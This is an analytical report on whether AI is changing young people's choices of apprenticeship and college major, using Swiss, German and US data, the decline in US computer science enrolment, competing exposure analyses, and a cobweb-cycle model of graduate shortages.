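Other Swiss sources give little sign that young people are turning away from office work. Commercial training was the most searched occupation on a private platform in German-speaking Switzerland in both 2024 and 2025, according to Yousty's *Die beliebtesten Lehrberufe 2025* (2025), although it could have lost many searches and still ranked first. *Der Druck auf Teenager bei der Lehrstellensuche steigt* (Rösli and Schlatter, 2025) reports that anyone seeking a commercial or IT apprenticeship still has to apply early and put in a lot of effort.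 In the small canton of Uri, commercial training remained among the five most popular choices for girls leaving school (Kanton Uri, 2026).

In *Transition Barometer April 2026*, Mousson (2026) estimates that Swiss firms are offering about 74,000 apprenticeships for 2026, similar to the previous four years. By spring, finance and ICT firms had filled a particularly high share of their places, while construction, which includes many of the manual trades said to be safer from AI, still had comparatively many open. Finance firms may recruit earlier, but if large numbers of young people had switched from office work to construction, construction places should have been easier to fill.

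German figures are mixed too. BIBB (2026), the federal institute for vocational training, reports that 15,501 women signed contracts to train in office management in 2025, only 1.4% fewer than in 2024. The number of women who signed contracts to train as medical assistants rose by 8%, to 16,680. Contracts in IT occupations fell by 14.3%, according to the trade union IG Metall.

That fall in contracts could reflect firms' decisions to train fewer people in IT as easily as teenagers' fears about working in it, and the count alone can't show which. Across all German occupations, young people's demand for training rose by 0.7% in 2025, while the number of places on offer fell by 4.6%.

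## Are students leaving the degrees most exposed to AI?

US students are leaving computer science in large numbers, but they don't seem to be leaving AI-exposed degrees as a whole. Many say AI has affected their choice of subject. In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 students working towards a bachelor's degree or an associate degree, which usually takes two years. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 47% had thought "a great deal" (14%) or "a fair amount" (33%) about changing their field of study because of AI, and 16% said they had already changed.

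The table combines figures from Axios, Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, and Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors*. A dash means none of them gives a figure.

| Students | Have thought about changing field because of AI | Say they have changed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 16% |
| Men | 60% | 21% |
| Women | 38% | 12% |
| Associate degree | 56% | 19% |
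| Bachelor's degree | 42% | 13% |
| Vocational subjects | 71% | 26% |
| Technology | 70% | 25% |
| Business | 54% | – |
| Humanities | 54% | – |
| Engineering | 52% | – |
| Healthcare | 34% | – |
| Natural sciences | 34% | – |

Some of the difference between men and women probably comes from what they study. *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?* (Light, 2026) found that men were over-represented in the third of majors most exposed to AI.

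Some students who changed field because of AI moved into technology. Of all those who changed, 26% moved into social sciences, 17% into business and 13% into technology, according to *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* (Shibu, 2026). The 25% in the table is the share of current technology students who had changed field because of AI, either by moving into technology or by switching from one technology subject to another. The 13% and 25% are consistent if about one student in twelve studies technology. Courtney Brown, a vice-president at Lumina, said some students were entering technology because they saw opportunity in AI, while others were leaving because they feared disruption. The figures don't show how many left, so we can't tell whether technology gained or lost students overall.

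The 16% may also be too high. Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026) reports that its respondents came from a non-random online panel. Careless answers especially inflate small percentages. If one respondent in ten had answered yes or no at random, they would account for about 5 of the 16 points, and the true share among the others would be about 12%.

Other surveys found similar figures. SurveyMonkey found that 10% of US students had switched because of AI, and 13% of respondents to the British survey by Prospects said AI had changed their career plans. Axios' *The big college major rethink* (2026) reports that 22% of respondents to a survey by the software company Superhuman had changed their major or their specialism within it because of worries about the job market, which is a broader reason than AI.

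Enrolment records show much less movement than these answers suggest. The United States had 16.2 million undergraduates in autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). If 16% of them had changed field because of AI, that would be about 2.6 million people. Computer science at four-year colleges lost only about 53,000 students in the year to autumn 2025. The survey also counts changes made in earlier years, and moves in opposite directions cancel out in enrolment totals. Some students may also have named AI as the reason for a change they would have made anyway.

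### How far has computer science fallen?

The National Student Clearinghouse collects records from colleges that account for 97% of enrolment at US degree-granting institutions eligible for federal student aid. Press reports quote several of its figures for the decline in enrolment in "computer and information sciences", its category for most computing degrees. The figures differ because they cover different terms and types of college.

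| Term, compared with a year earlier | Four-year colleges, undergraduates | Mainly associate degrees, some bachelor's | Two-year colleges | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025, preliminary | −7.7% | – | −5.8% | about −15% |
| Autumn 2025, final | −8.1% | −3.6% | – | −14.0% |
| Spring 2026 | −8.4% | −9.3% | −11.2% | – |
| Autumn 2026, preliminary | −12.4% | – | −12.3% | −10.4% |

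*Computer science enrollment is plunging* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, August 2026) compares an 8.4% fall in enrollment in spring with a 3.6% fall the previous autumn, but the two figures cover different types of college. The 8.4% is for four-year colleges, while the 3.6% is for colleges that award mainly associate degrees and some bachelor's degrees (National Student Clearinghouse, *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling*, 2026). Comparing them makes the decline look as if it had more than doubled in a few months, when the rate at four-year colleges had barely changed from 8.1% in autumn. The 8.1% and 8.4% can't be added together, because each compares a term with the same term a year earlier, so they mostly count the same missing students.

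The decline sped up in autumn 2026. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published on 29 October, reports a 12.4% drop at four-year colleges, while overall undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%. The final figures, due in January, may differ somewhat. A year earlier, the preliminary figures drew on only 49.4% of reporting colleges, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Preliminary Fall Report Shows Steady Undergraduate Enrollment Growth* (2025), but the estimates for four-year colleges and graduate students, reported in *As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall* and Higher Ed Dive, were within about a percentage point of the final ones.

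Four-year colleges had about 606,000 computing undergraduates in autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). The 8.1% fall implies that they had about 659,000 a year earlier. A further fall of 12.4% would leave about 531,000 now, nearly a fifth fewer than two years ago.

New students' interest may have dropped much further than that, because most students in the total chose their subject in earlier years. Suppose a college has four classes of 100 computing students each, and everyone finishes in four years without switching. The total of 400 would fall by 8.1% if the next entering class had only 68 students, and by another 12.4% a year later if the class after that had about 54. The total would then have shrunk by about a fifth, but the entering class by nearly half. The real drop among new students is smaller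 if some enrolled students have left computing.

MarketWatch (2026) reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in their final year but only 34 in the year below.

Computing students are also more likely than others to leave college. The Clearinghouse found that 85.0% of students who started a bachelor's degree in computer science in autumn 2024 were still in college a year later, the lowest share among the ten largest fields. In engineering, the share was 93.1%. The computer science share was only 1.3 points lower than for students who started in 2022, so dropping out explains little of the recent decline.

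### Where did the students go?

Some students probably moved to data science, which the Clearinghouse counts separately from computer science. The federal classification of degrees has included data science and data analytics since 2020, and by autumn 2025 nearly 80,000 students were enrolled in them.

The growth in data science is too small to account for the whole loss in computing. Computing lost about 53,000 undergraduates at four-year colleges and about 31,000 graduate students in the year to autumn 2025. This combined loss is larger than the total number of data science students, many of whom had enrolled before the decline began.

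The Clearinghouse figures are less useful for tracking moves into AI degrees, because a student who switches from computer science to an AI degree stays in the same total when a college records both under computer and information sciences. Such moves can't have caused the fall, though they may be common. Shibu describes a report by Niche, a website that reviews schools and colleges, in which students with technical interests were more interested in software engineering and AI specialities than in traditional programming.

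Students can also learn about AI without majoring in computing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the University of Florida offers more than 200 AI-related courses across all 16 of its colleges, and that 14,000 students a year take them. A psychology student who wants to build a mental health app may no longer see a reason to switch to a computing major.

Enrolment has grown in engineering and health but shrunk in computing. Undergraduate engineering enrolment rose at every type of college in autumn 2025, although graduate enrolment fell by 2.2%. In autumn 2026, the number of students in health majors rose by 6.2% at four-year colleges and 4.3% at two-year colleges.

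These totals don't show that students are choosing health programs instead of computing. Two-year colleges added 59,800 health students in autumn 2025, many of whom may never have considered a four-year computing degree. Biology also gained nearly 23,000 undergraduates at four-year colleges. Researchers would need to follow individual students between majors to find out who switched.

### Have exposed degrees shrunk as a group?

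Computer science is only one of the degrees that lead to AI-exposed work. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy research organisation, scored 39 groups of degrees for AI exposure, using the jobs their young graduates held between 2009 and 2019 and the same task ratings as Hartley and colleagues. Enrolment in the most exposed fifth of degrees was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. Engineering and other exposed degrees had gained more students than computer science had lost.

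Graduates of the most exposed degrees earn the most, which gives students a reason to accept some risk. By the basic formula for the value of a skill, with a 3% discount rate, an extra $20,000 a year with a 5% yearly risk of obsolescence is worth $250,000, the same as an extra $10,000 a year with a 1% yearly risk.

By contrast, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs reported in June 2026 a statistically significant shift away from majors more exposed to AI, with no such pattern before 2024–25. They linked more than 180 majors to the jobs that recent graduates held in 2022 to 2024, then scored each major by the risk that AI would displace workers in those jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *College students are voting with their feet on AI*, reports that computer science and computer programming each lost more than a tenth of their students in 2025–26, while enrolment in healthcare and engineering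 grew by about 3% on average.

Light measured enrolment in courses rather than majors, using the online catalogues and timetables of 1,019 colleges, which account for 58% of enrolment at non-profit four-year colleges and 43% at two-year ones. To measure how exposed 52 fields of study are to AI, Light extracted verb-object pairs from course descriptions, such as "analyze data" and "write essays". Each pair's score reflects how much language models can speed up work tasks that contain it. A field's exposure is the average score of its pairs, with common pairs counting more. Statistics, data science and computer science were the most exposed, followed by English and the social sciences.

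Light then estimated a model of roughly this form:

log(enrolment) = *b*(year) × exposure + controls

The controls adjust for the usual size of each field at each college, changes in each college's total enrolment, and differences between semesters. For each year, *b* measures how enrolment in more exposed fields, relative to less exposed ones, differed from 2022–23, the academic year ChatGPT was released. It was close to zero in earlier years, turned negative in 2023–24 and reached −0.015 by 2025–26.

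A field one standard deviation more exposed than another, roughly the gap between sociology and computer science, therefore lost about 1.5% of its enrolment relative to the less exposed field. This drop is statistically significant but far smaller than the fall in computing majors. One reason is that the estimate is an average across 52 fields, so it can be small even if one field has shrunk a lot. Another is that students from other majors also take programming courses, which can keep those courses full after the number of computing majors falls. Light's data also end before autumn 2026, when the decline sped up.

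AI may have both raised and lowered enrolment. Students who expect it to lower the pay for a skill have a reason to avoid the subject, but AI also makes the coursework easier, which could attract others. The 1.5% is the net result of these two effects, which Light could not separate.

Colleges have changed their courses only slightly. Light examined syllabuses from about 25 colleges and found that fewer than 1% mentioned AI tools before ChatGPT's release, while more than half had an AI policy by autumn 2025. But instructors reduced the weight of essays in grades by only about 11% of its earlier level, and they changed their grading much more slowly than they had in the pandemic.

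This could affect the value of a degree in an exposed subject, because employers can learn little about a student from a grade for homework that AI can do. In Education Next's *Higher Ed Has Withstood Past Innovative Shocks. AI Is Hitting Different*, Light said that high exposure was not a reason to avoid computer science or economics. Light worried more that students would let AI replace their own learning and graduate with fewer skills.

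### Why the analyses disagree

| | Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Lichtenberg on Goldman Sachs | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | How far AI can speed up tasks in graduates' jobs | Risk that AI displaces workers in graduates' jobs | How far AI can speed up tasks taught in courses |
| Engineering | High | Lower | Lower |
| Business | High | High for some majors | Lower |
| Main comparison | 2025 with 2017 | 2025–26 with the year before | 2025–26 with 2022–23 |
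| Main result | Most exposed fifth of degrees grew by 8% | Students moved away from riskier majors | Exposed fields lost about 1.5% per standard deviation |

Whether enrolment appears to have risen or fallen can depend on the starting year. MarketWatch reports that the number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 in 2025. That is a 91% rise since 2015 but a 17% fall since 2024. Most of the growth came before ChatGPT existed, so the rise since 2015 does not show that students are unafraid of AI.

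Eckhardt and Goldschlag's 8% has the same weakness, because about five of the eight years it covers came before ChatGPT's release. Their figures for the latest year, 2024 to 2025, are closer to Goldman's. Enrolment in the most exposed fifth of degrees rose only slightly. Across all degrees, the more exposed ones tended to grow less, though this trend narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

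The exposure score matters just as much, mainly because it determines whether engineering and business count as highly exposed. Suppose computing falls from 600 students to 550, engineering grows from 600 to 620 and business grows from 1,500 to 1,540. Exposed degrees have grown by 10 students, or 0.4%, if all three count as highly exposed, but have shrunk by 8% if only computing does.

Light used the same ratings of what language models can do as Eckhardt and Goldschlag, but applied them to different things. Engineers may spend much of their workday on reports and plans that AI can speed up, even if their college courses consisted mostly of other tasks. The score in Goldman Sachs' paper also separates jobs that AI may replace from jobs in which it helps people do more. *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost and Those It May Disrupt* reports that employment is falling in occupations at high risk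 of replacement and rising in those where AI is more likely to help. A student who expects AI to make engineers more productive could sensibly choose an engineering degree that scores high on exposure.

The recent comparisons are better than the one with 2017 for judging how students responded to ChatGPT, and they all point to a small shift away from exposed or risky degrees. But computing makes up much of that shift, so it would be worth repeating each analysis without computing degrees. If the pattern then disappeared, students would be reacting to something specific to computing rather than to AI exposure.

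The growth of data science also suggests that students are not simply avoiding exposed degrees. Data science ranks at the top for exposure on Light's score, and Goldman places the related field of statistics and decision sciences among the majors at highest risk of displacement. Students may want to work with AI while avoiding the programming jobs they think it will replace, or they may have chosen data science for its pay without considering the risk.

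### Would computer science have declined without AI?

Computer science enrolment can fall sharply without AI, as it did in the early 2000s after the collapse of the dot-com bubble, a boom in the shares of internet companies. Light found that computer science's share of enrolment fell in 2025–26 for the first time in about twenty years, but by much less than it did in the early 2000s.

Technology companies have again been laying people off after a boom, and junior software vacancies began falling relative to senior ones in mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release. Enrolment figures don't show whether students avoided computing because of this weaker job market or because they feared AI. Many students may not separate the two reasons, since some companies have blamed AI for their job cuts.

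Enrolment had also grown so fast that a fall was likely at some point. At the University of Tennessee, it had risen for nine years in a row. As more graduates compete for the same jobs, each has a harder time finding one, and later students have less reason to choose the subject. This could have ended the boom even if the number of programming jobs had stayed the same.

The timing of the fall in enrolment is consistent with either AI or the hiring slump as a cause. Goldman's economist Pierfrancesco Mei said students had historically taken a few years to respond to the job market, because they need time to see how older students fare and because majors are hard to change. A slump that began in 2022 could therefore have reduced enrolment in 2025. Mei thought publicity about AI might be making students react faster this time.

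Visa problems also contributed to the fall in graduate computing enrolment. KQED reports that federal policies disrupted student visas after the number of international graduate students had risen by about 50% over several years. International graduate enrolment across all subjects fell by about 10,000 in autumn 2025, and in spring 2026 it was 4.3% lower than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends* (2026). Computing lost about 31,000 graduate students in autumn 2025, so international students could account for the whole decline only if many of those who still enrolled had also switched from computing to other subjects.

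Visas can't explain the decline among undergraduates, because the number of international undergraduates rose in both terms. Matthew Holsapple, a research director at the Clearinghouse, said AI had also influenced the move away from computer science. But the Clearinghouse doesn't ask students for their reasons, so its figures can't confirm this.

*Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey of high-school, college and university students, reports that generative AI had minimal influence on high-school students' choice to study computing. But AI has become much better at programming since the survey, which also came before the steeper fall of autumn 2026.

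AI probably accounts for some of the decline, since many technology students say it has made them reconsider. The next recovery in technology hiring should help show how much. If students return to computing when companies start hiring juniors again, the hiring slump was probably the main cause, but if enrolment keeps falling despite plenty of vacancies, fear of AI would be a better explanation.

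### How flight from a field can cause a shortage

Students who leave a field because it has too many graduates may help create a shortage a few years later. Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite Ryoo and Rosen (2004), who found that engineering students respond to market conditions when they decide whether to enrol. They also cite studies that found similar responses among doctoral students in biomedical science and among college students in general. But a degree takes about four years, so students who respond to this year's job market will graduate into a different one.

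Suppose 100 students a year graduate in a field, and employers then cut annual openings for new graduates to 80, leaving 20 graduates without a suitable job. New students see this and overreact, so the number who start the degree equals the openings minus the surplus, or 80 − 20 = 60. In a shortage, they overreact in the other direction, and the number who start equals the openings plus the shortage. Four years after the cut, openings partly recover to 90 and stay there.

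| Year | Openings for new graduates | New graduates | Result | Students who start the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 20 too many | 60 |
| 5 | 90 | 60 | 30 too few | 120 |
| 9 | 90 | 120 | 30 too many | 60 |

The 60 students who start in year 1 graduate in year 5, when employers want 90. Pay rises, and 120 students start the degree. They graduate into a surplus in year 9, because employers still want only 90, and the cycle begins again. Economists call this a cobweb cycle, because the path of prices and quantities looks like a cobweb on a graph.

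The surplus also lasts for several years after students begin to leave, because those who graduate in years 2, 3 and 4 chose the field before the bad news. New students keep seeing graduates struggle, so they have little reason to choose it. At Carleton, 73 computer science majors are due to graduate in 2027 and only 34 in 2028. Employers recruiting there next spring will not yet see the drop.

The cycle depends on students assuming that current conditions will last. If students in year 1 realised that others were leaving, some would enrol, expecting less competition in year 5, and the shortage would be smaller. A student choosing a degree now can reason the same way, but has to guess how many others will leave and how many jobs AI will take.

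If AI keeps reducing the demand for graduates, there may be no shortage, because a shortage develops only when supply falls further than demand. With only 50 openings in year 5, the 60 graduates would still be 10 too many, and the students who left would have been right to do so.

Computing is also less prone to a severe shortage than fields that require a licence. Employers can hire self-taught programmers or graduates in data science, mathematics or engineering, but they can't hire a biologist as a nurse. Student numbers are also still high. Even after its 17% fall, the University of Tennessee had nearly twice as many computer science undergraduates in 2025 as in 2015.

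Health subjects could end up with a surplus of graduates if students keep moving into them faster than jobs appear. Nursing is partly protected because its programmes have limited places, as Lichtenberg notes. That limit also means that some students who turn to nursing to escape AI won't get in.
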